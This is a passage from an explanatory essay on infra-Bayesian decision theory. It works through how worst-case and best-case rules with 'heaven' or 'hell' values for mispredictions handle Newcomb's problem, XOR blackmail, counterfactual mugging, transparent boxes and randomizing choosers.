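Another reader suggested that best-case reasoning might do everything the worst-case rule does in infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy agreed that the two rules lead to the same behaviour in Newcomb's problem, but said that only the worst-case rule gives a guarantee. If a program uses that rule, and one of its hypotheses is true and can be learned, in the long run the program gets at least the expected utility that the hypothesis guarantees. In the example with the uncertain prize, if the predictor is accurate, the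 pessimist is sure to get 1, while the optimist may get only 0.5.

### Pairing the rule with the wrong value

Each rule needs its own extreme value. These are the scores for one-boxing and two-boxing under all four combinations:

| | Heaven value (100) | Hell value (−100) |
|---|---|---|
| **Worst-case rule** | 10 and 1: one box | −100 and −100: tie |
| **Best-case rule** | 100 and 100: tie | 10 and 1: one box |

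A pessimist with a hell value expects the predictor to be wrong about her whatever she does. Appel describes her as giving up, since every policy is then equally good, and advises against the combination. An optimist with a heaven value also has no reason to prefer either act, because she expects to reach heaven whichever she chooses.

The wrong pairings leave one-boxing and two-boxing tied, but a tie-breaking rule can break the tie in this example. Under leximin, the pessimist with a hell value then compares the second-worst payoffs, 10 and 1, and takes one box.

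### How extreme the value has to be

Let M be the value of any misprediction. The payoffs from correct forecasts stay as they were:

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | 10 | M |
| **Take two boxes** | M | 1 |

Under the worst-case rule, one-boxing scores the smaller of 10 and M, and two-boxing scores the smaller of 1 and M. If M is more than 1, the first score is higher and the rule recommends one-boxing. If M is 1 or less, both scores are M and the acts tie.

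Under the best-case rule, one-boxing scores the larger of 10 and M, and two-boxing scores the larger of 1 and M. If M is less than 10, the rule recommends one-boxing. If M is 10 or more, both acts score M, so they tie.

The value M assigned to a misprediction therefore need not be as extreme as "heaven" or "hell" suggests. The pessimist takes one box if M is higher than 1, the payoff of a correctly predicted two-boxer, and the optimist does so if M is lower than 10, the payoff of a correctly predicted one-boxer. Any M between 1 and 10 satisfies both conditions. If M is 5, the pessimist compares worst cases of 5 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing, the optimist compares best cases of 10 and 5, and both take one box.

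A moderate value can still distort the scores without changing which is higher. With M at 5, the pessimist values one-boxing at 5, although she would get 10 from an accurate predictor. She would therefore accept a certain 7 to walk away, which she would refuse with M at 100. M must be at least as high as every payoff from a correct forecast for the worst-case scores to be right, and at least as low as every such payoff for the best-case scores to be right.

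More acts make the pessimist's condition stricter. Suppose there are three acts, which pay 10, 6 and 1 when the predictor foresees them. If M is 4, their worst-case scores are 4, 4 and 1, so the first two tie. The pessimist is sure to choose the best act only if M is above 6, the second-highest payoff. The optimist still only needs M to be below 10.

The example of the driver with the windshield shows that M, the value assigned to a wrong prediction, need not be extreme. In the version where the man guesses in advance whether she will pay, a correct guess means she loses $10 if she pays and $400 if she refuses. She pays under the worst-case rule if M is above −400 and under the best-case rule if M is below −10, so a value of −100 makes her pay under both. Causal and evidential decision theory disagree about this version, so choosing M amounts to siding with one of them.

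### Rules between the two extremes

The other rules also favour one box, provided that M is finite. The reason is easiest to see with the columns relabelled "forecast right" and "forecast wrong":

| | Forecast right | Forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | 10 | M |
| **Take two boxes** | 1 | M |

One-boxing is better in the first column and equal in the second, so in this table it dominates. A rule can miss its advantage only by ignoring the first column, which is what the worst-case rule does when M is too low and the best-case rule does when M is too high. Rules that give some weight to both columns don't have this problem. In the original layout, with one column for each forecast, they recommend one box for the following reasons:

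- Hurwicz, with t strictly between 0 and 1: one-boxing scores higher by 9t if M is 10 or more, and by 9(1 − t) if M is 1 or less. For M between 1 and 10 the lead is t(M − 1) + (1 − t)(10 − M), which is also positive.
- Equal weights: the averages are (10 + M)/2 and (1 + M)/2, so one-boxing leads by 4.5 whatever M is.
- Minimax regret: with M at 100, the largest regret is 90 for one-boxing and 99 for two-boxing. With M at −100, it is 101 for one-boxing and 110 for two-boxing. One-boxing has the smaller largest regret at every finite M.

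So the trick can still work for a chooser who gives up the pure worst-case rule, but under these other rules M must be finite. If M is infinite, a Hurwicz chooser who gives any weight to the best case scores both acts as infinite, so the 10 and the 1 no longer affect her choice. If M is minus infinity, she scores both acts as minus infinity as long as she gives any weight to the worst case. Equal weights and minimax regret have the same problem. The pure worst-case rule can handle an infinite heaven because it never includes that value in a score.

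These results also depend on giving both mispredictions the same value. Suppose that the chooser keeps whatever is in the boxes and receives a bonus of 100 for a misprediction:

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | 10 | 100 |
| **Take two boxes** | 111 | 1 |

The worst-case rule still recommends one box, by 10 to 1. Equal weights recommends both boxes, by 56 to 55, and so does minimax regret, because the largest regrets are 101 for one-boxing and 99 for two-boxing. The Hurwicz rule recommends one box only if her pessimism weight t is above 0.55, which is also the predictor accuracy above which one-boxing has the higher expected payoff. The thresholds match because, with the bonus, the worst case of each act is a correct forecast and the best case is a wrong one, so t enters the calculation exactly as the predictor's accuracy would. With a penalty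 of 100 instead of a bonus, the worst case is a wrong forecast and the best case is a correct one, so she takes one box only if t is below 0.45.

Under the worst-case rule, either a common value or a large enough bonus works. A chooser who follows a mixed rule must replace the payoffs completely, which removes the payoff of 11 that made two-boxing attractive.

### Both forecasts must stay possible

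So far the chooser has admitted every probability for the forecast, including certainty either way. The trick can go wrong if she narrows this set. Let q again be the chance that the predictor forecast one-boxing, whatever she then does. One-boxing is worth 10q + M(1 − q), and two-boxing is worth Mq + (1 − q). The scores depend on the range of q:

| Range of q | Worst-case rule, M = 100 | Best-case rule, M = −100 |
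|---|---|---|
| **0 to 1** | 10 and 1: one box | 10 and 1: one box |
| **0.3 to 0.5** | 55 and 30.7: one box | −45 and −29.3: two boxes |
| **0.5 to 0.7** | 37 and 50.5: two boxes | −23 and −49.5: one box |

In the last row, the pessimist thinks a one-box forecast is at least as likely as not. Taking both boxes gives her at least an even chance of reaching heaven, so she takes both. In the middle row, a two-box forecast is likelier, so she takes one box in the hope of proving it wrong. The optimist instead does what the likelier forecast predicts, to stay out of hell.

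With M this large, the chance of a misprediction outweighs the prizes of 10 and 1 for both choosers. The correct forecasts determine both scores only if the set includes a distribution that makes a one-box forecast certain and another that makes a two-box forecast certain. Evidence about which forecast the predictor made, without evidence of how the forecast depends on the choice, can make the recommendation worse, even though evidence that narrows the range is welcome in most decisions.

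### Accuracy as an assumption

Kosoy gives a wrong prediction a heaven value so that a chooser who follows the worst-case rule plans for a correct forecast. The value doesn't mean that she would be delighted by a mistake, and she won't receive 100 if she takes one box and finds it empty. As Kosoy said on AXRP, the value doesn't conflict with anything the chooser observes, because a good predictor never makes a mistake for her to see. She can therefore attach any value to a wrong prediction.

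This reasoning assumes that the predictor is good. None of the four steps uses the predictor's record, and the scores are 10 and 1 whether it has been right a thousand times or has never made a forecast. So the rule's recommendation to take one box is no evidence that the forecast will be right. The same is true of the optimist's hell value. Without that value, her optimism made her hope for a mistake, so she isn't predicting accuracy out of optimism.

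If the premise is false, the chooser can lose by using the trick. Suppose the predictor fills the box when a fair coin lands heads. One-boxing then yields 5 on average and two-boxing yields 6, but a chooser who uses the trick still takes one box. If the predictor always forecasts two-boxing, she gets 0, although the worst-case rule scored one-boxing at 10. That score is a guaranteed minimum only if the forecast is correct. A pessimist who is worried about the predictor itself has no reason to use a heaven value, because the worst case of one-boxing, in the ordinary sense, is still 0.

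Aryal and colleagues avoid having to value mispredictions by giving their program the predictor's exact accuracy. A chooser can also combine a known error rate with a heaven value. She includes the predictor's mistakes in each environment, at their ordinary payoffs, and assigns heaven only to environments that belong to an act other than hers. If the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, the worst-case scores are 9 for taking one box and 2 for taking both. If it is right half the time, the scores are 5 and 6, so she takes both boxes.

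According to Aryal and colleagues, their program takes one box for the correct reason, whereas evidential decision theory does so without accurately modelling the problem's causal structure. Their experiment gives this only modest support, because they supplied the rule that makes the prediction depend on the policy, and the program then found the policy with the highest reward. A causal decision theorist would dispute the rule, or say that it describes the choice of a policy before the prediction and not the choice of boxes after it.

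### Crossing out the impossible cells

A critic of infra-Bayesianism objected that the heaven value is unnecessary. A chooser who wants to ignore mispredictions could cross out those two cells, leaving one-boxing with 10 and two-boxing with 1, and would need no rule for uncertainty. The critic argued that giving the cells an enormous value, so that the minimum ignores them, makes the theory appear to solve the problem when it assumed the answer from the start. Another reader pointed out that an evidential decision theorist who is certain that the predictor is right would get the same result.

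Both observations are correct for this table. When M is at least 10, taking the minimum of a row gives the same payoff that crossing out would leave. Evidential decision theory also gives 10 and 1 if the accuracy is 100 percent. Someone who only wants to know whether to take one box or two can find out more simply without the trick.

Kosoy at first regarded the trick as ad hoc. On AXRP she said that she and Appel later found a reason for the value. They allowed hypotheses in which an event is impossible, and represented such an event by an empty set of possibilities. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, because adding members to a set can lower its minimum but never raise it, so the empty set's minimum must be at least as high as any other set's. An impossible event therefore has an infinite worst-case value without a separate rule to assign it.

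The same convention makes the maximum over an empty set minus infinity, because adding members can only raise a maximum. So the pessimist's heaven and the optimist's hell both arise when a cell has been crossed out and the rule still has to give it a value.

Appel reached the heaven value by another route, through the translation of one kind of hypothesis into another. A third-person hypothesis describes complete histories of the world, including what the chooser does in them. A first-person hypothesis takes her act as an input and gives the results. To choose, she needs the second kind, but her beliefs may come in the first. With an accurate predictor, Newcomb's problem has only two possible histories:

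- the predictor forecasts one-boxing, she takes one box and gets 10
- the predictor forecasts two-boxing, she takes both boxes and gets 1

Since she has no probability for either history, her set contains every distribution over the two. To value taking one box, she supposes that she takes it. The second history contradicts this supposition, so it is impossible and gets the highest possible value. The worst remaining case is the first history, worth 10. The same method gives 1 for taking both boxes. These results match the table with the heaven value, but here nobody had to add that value by hand. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* develops the approach with supracontributions, which are more general than sets of probabilities, and applies it to the opaque box and to versions where the chooser sees something first.

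This answers the complaint that the value is arbitrary, but not the complaint about accuracy. The list of histories left out every misprediction, so the chooser had already assumed the conclusion that the predictor is accurate.

### Where the trick and evidential reasoning differ

If a distribution gives some probability to histories that contradict the act, crossing them out leaves probabilities that sum to less than 1. An evidential decision theorist rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. The infra-Bayesian method leaves them unchanged and assigns the highest possible utility to the missing probability.

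The worst-case rule should value a wrong prediction at the highest possible utility. Suppose that utilities run from 0 to 1, and that an act has utility u under two admissible distributions, one giving it a probability of 0.2 and the other 0.8. If the missing probability counted as 0, the values would be 0.2u and 0.8u. The minimum would come from the distribution that makes the act unlikely, which is the wrong one for judging its results. If the missing probability counts as 1, the values are 0.8 + 0.2u and 0.2 + 0.8u. The second is lower whenever u is below 1, so the minimum comes from the distribution that makes the act likely. The best-case rule takes the maximum instead, so the missing probability should count as 0 for the value to come from that same distribution.

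The choice between rescaling and filling in matters in the cosmic ray problem, an older objection to evidential decision theory that Appel reworks. An agent can go left for a utility of 0.4 or right for 0.5. A cosmic ray may flip its act and corrupt its later decisions, which gives a utility of 0. The agent is 99.9 percent sure that it will go left, and believes that it would go right only if a ray struck. Going right is then evidence of a ray, so an agent that follows evidential decision theory goes left and never tests its low estimate of going right.

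Appel calculates the infra-Bayesian values for three versions of the problem. The last column adds what a worst-case chooser would get by rescaling each distribution:

| Admissible distributions | Filling in: left and right | Rescaling: left and right |
|---|---|---|
| **Only one: left without a ray 99.9%, right with a ray 0.1%** | 0.4006 and 0.999 | 0.4 and 0 |
| **Left without a ray for certain, or right with a ray for certain** | 0.4 and 0 | 0.4 and 0 |
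| **Left without a ray 99.9% and right with a ray 0.1%, or right without a ray 99.9% and left with a ray 0.1%** | 0.4006 and 0.5005 | 0 and 0 |

In the first version, filling in recommends going right only because the agent was almost sure that it wouldn't, which gives going right a score of 0.999. The same calculation would recommend a disastrous act if the agent thought it unlikely enough. Narrow ranges caused this problem in Newcomb's table, where the pessimist acted against the likelier forecast, and Appel's remedy is the same. The agent should represent its own act with a set of distributions instead of a single one, and for each act it might perform, the set should contain a distribution that makes the act likely.

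The other two versions follow this advice. In the second, going right causes the ray to strike, and both methods recommend left. In the third, the agent is free to go either way and a ray rarely strikes. Filling in recommends right, which is clearly correct. Rescaling leaves a tie at 0, because for each act there is a distribution under which only a ray would cause it. The agreement with evidential decision theory in Newcomb's problem therefore depends on a feature of that problem, namely that a correctly forecast act leads to the same payoff under every admissible distribution. But the infra-Bayesian method does better here only when the agent has chosen a suitable set of distributions, based on its understanding of how acts and rays are connected.

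## Handling predictions of what one would do after seeing something

When the chooser learns nothing before she acts, a forecast of her act is also a forecast of her whole policy. But some predictors forecast what she would do if she saw a particular thing, and that forecast may determine whether she ever sees it. If she never does, a wrong forecast can go unnoticed, and then neither the heaven value nor the hell value has any effect.

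### Why the chooser needs a policy

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a wealthy trading program and a researcher who has its code and can predict it perfectly. The researcher can plant a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the program pays $100 million within a day. He plants it only if he is confident that the program will pay. Once the virus is in place, paying is cheaper than refusing, so causal decision theory recommends paying. The researcher foresees this and plants the virus, which he would not do if he predicted that the program would refuse to pay.

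The advantage of refusing appears only when one compares the policies "pay if there is a virus" and "refuse if there is a virus". Soares and Fallenstein point out that choosing between policies loses nothing, because one of the policies is to respond to each observation however looks best at the time. A causal decision theorist can agree that refusing is the right policy to build into the program and still say that refusing is a $50 million mistake once the virus is there.

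Choosing a policy doesn't by itself connect the policy to the forecast. Suppose the researcher copied the program's original code long ago and forecasts from that copy. If the program compares whole policies by their causal effects, it still treats the forecast as fixed, because nothing it does now can affect the copy, so it pays. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory in which the program and its copy must reach the same decision, but in 2015 they knew of no satisfactory way to formalize this. Infra-Bayesianism uses the heaven value to connect the policy to the forecast.

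### Putting the predicted policy into the state

In 2025 Brittany Gelb set out a way to encode such problems in infra-Bayesianism. It measures outcomes by loss, from 0 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst, so the worst case is now the highest expected loss. The method works like this:

1. Make the predicted policy part of the state of the world, along with everything observed so far. Admit every policy as a possible prediction, with no weights.
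2. For each predicted policy, use the rules of the problem to find the probability of each observation.
3. After each observation, compare the chooser's action with the predicted one. If they match, continue. If they differ, end the branch and drop its probability.
4. Multiply the probability of each remaining branch by its loss, and add up the results. A dropped branch adds nothing, as if its loss were 0.
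5. Find the highest total for each of the chooser's policies, and recommend the policy whose highest total is lowest.

A dropped branch has a loss of 0, the best possible loss, which is the heaven value. Gelb interprets the missing probability as the probability of a logical contradiction. The third step compares actions only after observations that actually occur, so the branch continues if the chooser's policy and the predicted policy differ only on observations that don't occur.

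### A letter about termites

In a problem called XOR blackmail, after the "exclusive or" of logic, a homeowner has a 1 percent chance of a termite infestation that would cost her $1 million. An honest predictor finds out whether she has termites and may then send her a letter that explains its rule and asks for $1,000. It sends the letter only if one of these is true:

- she has no termites, and she will pay when she gets the letter
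- she has termites, and she will refuse when she gets the letter

As *termite dilemma* explains, an evidential decision theorist pays because, once the letter has arrived, paying is evidence that there are no termites and refusing is evidence that there are, and losing $1,000 is much better than losing $1 million. A causal decision theorist refuses, because paying can't remove termites.

Gelb sets the loss at 1 for the infestation, 0.001 for the payment and 0 for no cost:

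| | Forecast: pay | Forecast: refuse | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pay** | 0.01099 | 0 | 0.01099 |
| **Refuse** | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If the predictor correctly forecasts that she will pay, the letter comes whenever there are no termites. She then loses 0.001 with probability 0.99 and 1 with probability 0.01, for an expected loss of 0.01099. If it wrongly forecasts that she will refuse, the letter comes only when there are termites. Her payment would contradict the forecast, so that branch is excluded. In the remaining 99 percent of cases, she has neither a letter nor termites.

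If she refuses and the forecast is correct, the letter comes only when there are termites, which gives a loss of 0.01. If the forecast is wrong, the letter comes in the 99 percent of cases without termites, and her refusal then contradicts the forecast. That leaves the 1 percent of cases with termites and no letter, which again gives a loss of 0.01.

The encoding therefore recommends refusing, as causal decision theory does. The difference of 0.00099 is worth $990, the average amount a payer spends without any benefit. Her policy doesn't affect the chance of termites, only whether the letter comes when she has them or when she doesn't.

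Soares and Fallenstein give a version with much higher stakes. A program has a 0.4 percent chance of losing $150 million in a scandal, and a researcher who follows the same rule asks it for $100 million. A program that pays loses $100.2 million on average, and one that refuses loses $0.6 million. An evidential chooser would also commit to refusing if it could do so before any message arrived, because its policy is not yet evidence about the scandal.

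### Paying after the coin lands heads

In *counterfactual mugging*, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the chooser for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, causal and evidential decision theory both imply that she should keep her money, because paying would neither cause a gain nor be evidence of one.

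On Gelb's scale, winning $10,000 is a loss of 0, losing $100 is a loss of 1, and ending with no change is a loss of about 0.99:

| | Forecast: pay | Forecast: refuse | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pay** | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| **Refuse** | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

If the predictor correctly expects an agent to pay, she has an even chance of the worst outcome and the best, for a loss of 0.5. If it wrongly expects her to refuse, her payment ends the heads branch, and she gets nothing on tails, which adds half of 0.99. If it correctly expects her to refuse, she always ends with no change. The encoding therefore recommends paying. In money, the policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, compared with nothing for refusing.

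Paying after heads is harder to accept than refusing to pay for the letter, because she gives up $100 and gets nothing in return. An ordinary update would discard the tails branch and, with it, her reason to pay. The infra-Bayesian update, as Aryal and colleagues describe it, keeps the value of the branches that an observation rules out as a constant in the calculation. After heads, with correct forecasts, paying scores 0.5 plus 0 carried over from tails, and refusing scores 0.495 plus 0.495, where lower is better. These totals are the same as before the toss, so she has no reason to change her plan. The program that Aryal and colleagues built uses this update, but they leave problems with several steps to future work, so their experiments don't cover a case like this.

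### Transparent boxes

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the second box only if it forecasts that the chooser would take just that box upon seeing it full. A chooser who sees it full can take that box for 10 or both boxes for 11. Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend taking the two boxes, since she can see the prize and her act is no longer evidence about it. But a good predictor would leave the second box empty for anyone who reasons this way, so she usually gets 1.

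Levinstein and Soares argue in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that both theories face fatal counterexamples, and they propose functional decision theory instead. According to MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an agent following this theory chooses the output of its decision algorithm that has the best effects across all instances of that algorithm. If the predictor runs the same algorithm to make its forecast, the agent's choice also determines the forecast, so the agent takes one box.

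Yudkowsky and Soares defend this choice in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). They observe that causal and evidential choosers would both commit to one-boxing if told about the game in advance, and they argue that a rational agent should never expect new information to make her worse off. An evidential chooser gets 10 when the box is opaque and 1 when it is transparent, so she would pay not to see inside.

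In a review of the theory, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that such arguments rest on the premise that a pattern of behaviour is rational if it is good for the agent. Someone who rejects this premise can take both boxes here for the same reason as in the original problem.

### A wrong forecast that nobody tests

With two acts and two possible observations, the chooser has four policies. Let 2-1 stand for taking both boxes if the second box is empty and only one if it is full, so that the first number is always her act on seeing it empty. The pessimist's table, with a heaven value for every contradiction, is:

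| | Forecast 1-1 (full) | Forecast 1-2 (empty) | Forecast 2-1 (full) | Forecast 2-2 (empty) | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1-1** | 10 | 0 | 10 | heaven | 0 |
| **1-2** | heaven | 0 | heaven | heaven | 0 |
| **2-1** | 10 | heaven | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| **2-2** | heaven | heaven | heaven | 1 | 1 |

With a correct forecast, 2-1 pays 10 and 2-2 pays 1, but the worst-case rule scores both at 1. The score for 2-1 comes from the 1 at the end of the third row, where the predictor wrongly thinks that she would take both boxes if the second one were full, and so leaves it empty. She sees the empty box and takes both, as forecast. Her choice doesn't prove the predictor wrong, because only taking one box when the second was full could do that.

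Gelb finds the same tie, at a loss of 0.999. Repeating the game doesn't help, because the pessimist learns to expect an empty box under either policy. A tie-breaking rule could select 2-1, but its score would still be wrong, so she would accept a guaranteed 2 to stay away from the boxes, although an accurate predictor would give her 10.

### Pseudocausality

*Pseudocausality* fails here. A problem satisfies this condition if it has a best policy that can't be made worse by changing only its choices in situations the changed policy never reaches. Policies are judged by their results under the problem's true rules, in which the predictor reads the chooser's actual policy.

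The transparent boxes violate the condition because 2-2 differs from 2-1 only when the second box is full, and a player who follows 2-2 never sees a full box. Treating 1-1 as the best policy instead doesn't help, because 1-2 differs from 1-1 only when the second box is full, and a player who follows 1-2 never sees that either. The termite letter satisfies the condition because the worse policy is to pay, and a player who pays gets the letter 99 percent of the time. Counterfactual mugging satisfies it because a player who refuses sees heads half the time.

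Gelb proved a theorem about problems that satisfy pseudocausality. Suppose the chooser faces such a problem again and again, and gives later episodes almost as much weight as earlier ones. As the weights become equal, the lowest worst-case loss in the encoding approaches the lowest loss in the problem itself. Policies that approach the optimum in the encoding also approach it in the problem. In outline, the proof goes as follows:

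1. A correct forecast is always among the admissible ones, so the worst case is never better than the result with a correct forecast.
2. Let the chooser follow the best policy in every episode. Pseudocausality implies that a forecast can make an episode worse than it should be only if she has some chance of contradicting it.
3. Each harmful forecast therefore leaves at most a share s of the probability, with s below 1. After m harmful forecasts, at most s^m remains.
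4. Only the remaining probability contributes to the loss. A few harmful forecasts affect only a few episodes, and many of them leave almost no probability, so neither matters in a long enough run.

The second step fails with the transparent boxes. The forecast 2-2 harms a player who follows 2-1, but she has no chance of contradicting it.

### A predictor that sometimes slips

Adding a little noise restores pseudocausality. Suppose that when the predictor forecasts that the player would two-box on seeing a full box, it still fills the box with probability 0.01. A player who follows 2-2 then sometimes sees a full box. Gelb's losses for this version are 0 for both prizes, about 0.001 for the large prize alone and about 0.999 for the small prize alone.

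In a single episode, the two policies still tie. Against the forecast 2-2, each gets the small prize with probability 0.99. In the remaining case, 2-1 contradicts the forecast and 2-2 wins both prizes, and on this scale both count as a loss of 0. Repetition breaks the tie, because a contradiction in any episode ends the whole history, including the losses from earlier episodes. If the forecast is 2-2 in all of n episodes, the average loss of 2-1 is 0.999 × 0.99^n. The worst-case averages are:

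| Episodes | Policy 2-1 | Policy 2-2 |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| **2** | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| **100** | 0.366 | 0.989 |
| **1,000** | 0.037 | 0.989 |

In the last row, the worst case for 2-1 is a predictor that is wrong in about 100 episodes and right in the others. As the number of episodes grows, the loss approaches 0.001, her loss when the predictor is always right.

People disagree about whether the failure without noise is a serious fault. The critic who called the heaven value circular sees the failure as confirmation. Kosoy replies that a learner who sees something that a hypothesis rules out has to discard that hypothesis and act on the others she has. So she can't use the hypothesis that the box will be empty to decide what to do with a full one. A reader objected that learners ought to solve such problems anyway, and Kosoy answered that there is probably a theorem showing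 that no learner can.

In infra-Bayesian physicalism, a related theory of Kosoy's, pseudocausality is not quite the right condition. Kosoy says that an agent of this kind would take one box in a straightforward repeated version of the transparent game, but might go wrong in other problems. In one such problem, the agent presses button A or button B and then plays Newcomb's problem, and the predictor fills the box only if the agent would take one box whichever button it had pressed. The agent might take both boxes, because it doesn't regard a version of itself that pressed the unintended button as really itself.

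### The optimist's untested hope

The optimist has the opposite difficulty, as a worked calculation shows. With a hell value for every contradiction, the table for the same transparent boxes, without noise, is:

| | Forecast 1-1 (full) | Forecast 1-2 (empty) | Forecast 2-1 (full) | Forecast 2-2 (empty) | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1-1** | 10 | 0 | 10 | hell | 10 |
| **1-2** | hell | 0 | hell | hell | 0 |
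| **2-1** | 10 | hell | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| **2-2** | hell | hell | hell | 1 | 1 |

Each score is what the policy gets when the predictor is correct, so the optimist chooses well. The third row still contains the untested error that caused a problem for the pessimist, but the optimist scores that row by its best outcome, 10.

Now change the predictor's rule, as Gelb does in another version. The predictor leaves the second box empty only if it forecasts that the chooser would take both boxes upon seeing it empty. The best policy is now 1-2. Because she would take only the empty box, the predictor fills it, and she then takes both boxes for 11. The optimist's table is:

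| | Forecast 1-1 (full) | Forecast 1-2 (full) | Forecast 2-1 (empty) | Forecast 2-2 (empty) | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1-1** | 10 | hell | hell | hell | 10 |
| **1-2** | hell | 11 | hell | hell | 11 |
| **2-1** | 10 | hell | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| **2-2** | hell | 11 | 1 | 1 | 11 |

The optimist scores 1-2 and 2-2 equally, at 11, but a player who follows 2-2 gets only 1 if the predictor is correct. She is hoping the predictor wrongly expects her to take an empty box and leave the other. She would then find the box full and take both, as predicted, so the error about what she would do with an empty box would never be exposed. The pessimist avoids this mistake. With heaven in place of hell, the lowest values in the four rows are 10, 11, 1 and 1, so she chooses 1-2, which Gelb also finds to be the best policy.

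The pessimist undervalues the best policy when a worse one differs from it only in situations that the *worse* policy never reaches. The optimist overvalues a worse policy when the two differ only in situations that the *best* policy never reaches. In both cases, the chooser does what the predictor expected in every situation that the forecast brings about. The table therefore contains an ordinary payoff instead of heaven or hell, and neither trick rules out the wrong forecast.

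The optimist may rank a worse policy equal to the best one, but never above it. If the predictor is wrong about her and the error is never tested, she gets only what the predicted policy would earn, which is at most what the best policy earns. The pessimist can strictly prefer a worse policy, as she does when she accepts the certain payoff of 2.

Noise also helps the optimist. Suppose that when the predictor would otherwise fill the box, it leaves it empty 1 percent of the time, and that hell is worth −100. If the forecast is 1-2, policy 2-2 scores 0.99 × 11 − 0.01 × 100 = 9.89, while policy 1-2 scores 10.89.

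### When an error is rare or far away

A detectable prediction error may still affect a policy's score too little if the heaven value is finite. In the pessimist's table, suppose the heaven value is 100 and the predictor fills the box 1 percent of the time when it forecasts 2-2. Policy 2-1 then has a worst case of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99, and 2-2 has a worst case of 1.10. She chooses correctly, but she values her policy at about 2, when an accurate predictor would give her 10. The heaven value must be at least 901 for the score to reach 10. If the predictor fills the box by mistake only once in a million times, the heaven value must be about 9 million.

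Appel makes this point with Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares consider equivalent to the transparent boxes. A driver finds someone stranded in the desert and takes her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him when they arrive. In Appel's version, someone who would pay reaches town 99 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for someone who would refuse. Death is worth 0, surviving and paying 0.4, and surviving without paying 0.5. The policy of paying is therefore worth 0.396 and the policy of refusing 0.005.

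In the encoding, the payer also has to consider a driver who wrongly expects her to refuse. She proves him wrong only if she reaches town, which happens 1 percent of the time. If heaven is worth 100, this case is worth 1, and her worst case is still 0.396. If heaven is worth 1, this case is worth only 0.01 and becomes her worst case. She still pays, because refusing scores 0.005, but Appel warns that a small change to the problem could lead to the wrong decision. If she could instead walk to a hut for a guaranteed 0.05, she would do so under the lower heaven value, although waiting for the driver and paying him is worth almost eight times as much.

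Delay has the same effect as rarity if the chooser gives less weight to later rewards. If each round counts 1 percent less than the one before, a heaven value of 100 that is 500 rounds away is worth about 0.66 today. A predictor could then fill today's box according to a wrong forecast of what she will do in round 500, and the prospect of exposing the error would hardly affect her score.

Appel's early account of infra-Bayesian decision theory requires that changes to an agent's policy in the far future have little effect on what happens now. This allows a predictor to fill the box if it expects the agent to take one box in each of the next 100 rounds, but not to make the prize depend on the agent taking one box in every round forever.

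Appel first gave heaven infinite value, so that any positive chance of exposing an error would be enough, but later preferred a finite value because the infinite one required many extra technical conditions. Even an infinite value doesn't help with a perfect predictor and transparent boxes, where the chance is exactly zero. For that case, Appel allowed some zero-probability events to count as possible, and gave such a chance of heaven infinite value as well. The worst case for 2-1 is then a correct forecast, and the pessimist scores the policy at 10.

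## Deciding what the predictor can see: intentions, odds or the result of a coin

So far the chooser has settled on an act or a policy, and the predictor has forecast it. She could also toss a coin and do whatever it selects. Her intention to follow the coin does not determine which act she performs, and the value of tossing depends on what the predictor can find out besides this intention.

### Three things a predictor might know

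Suppose that in Newcomb's problem she takes one box if a fair coin lands heads and both boxes if it lands tails. An online post, *How to formalize predictors*, distinguishes three things the predictor might learn about her:

- the odds: she has an even chance of taking one box
- an independent sample: a second coin with the same odds selects an act, and the predictor forecasts that act
- the result: the predictor knows how her own coin will land

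A reader of the post matched these to predictors with different abilities. A predictor that can read only her mind knows the odds before the toss and the result only afterwards. If it can also calculate the movements of her hand and the air, it knows the result in advance, unless the coin depends on quantum events. A predictor that has already watched the whole history of the universe knows the result even then.

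The post favours the independent sample. To know the result, the predictor would have to foresee her thinking and every source of randomness she might use. If the predictor knows only her exact odds, the problem is that her expected payoff can jump. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box unless she is certain to take both. If she takes both with probability 0.9, she can expect 10.9, and with probability 0.99 she can expect 10.99, but with probability 1 she gets only 1. She can always do better by moving closer to 1 without reaching it, so no policy is best. Another reader replied that a decision theory could accept this, as long as it ranks the available options correctly.

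*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, mostly avoids such jumps by assuming that payoffs change continuously with the odds. The paper argues that this is realistic because someone who has a program's code may be unable to extract its exact probabilities, but can always estimate them by running it many times.

Using a coin can be worthwhile if the predictor takes several samples of the chooser's decision. Suppose it draws three and fills the box if at least two of them are one-boxing. If the chooser takes both boxes 2 percent of the time, the box is full with probability 0.9988 and she can expect about 10.008, slightly more than the 10 she would get by always taking one box. With very many samples, she could take both boxes almost half the time and expect nearly 10.5. Neal also notes that randomizing may be worthwhile against a predictor that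 runs several somewhat unreliable simulations of the chooser.

### A coin against an unknown state

The effect of a coin on each decision rule is easiest to see with two acts that pay 1 and 0 in opposite states:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Right** | 0 | 1 |
| **Fair coin** | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row assumes that the state doesn't depend on how the coin lands. If it can depend on this, the worst case is state 2 whenever the coin selects left and state 1 whenever it selects right, so the coin always pays 0. In the best case it always pays 1. The scores are:

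| | Left or right | Coin, state can't depend on the result | Coin, state can depend on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Worst-case rule** | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Best-case rule** | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
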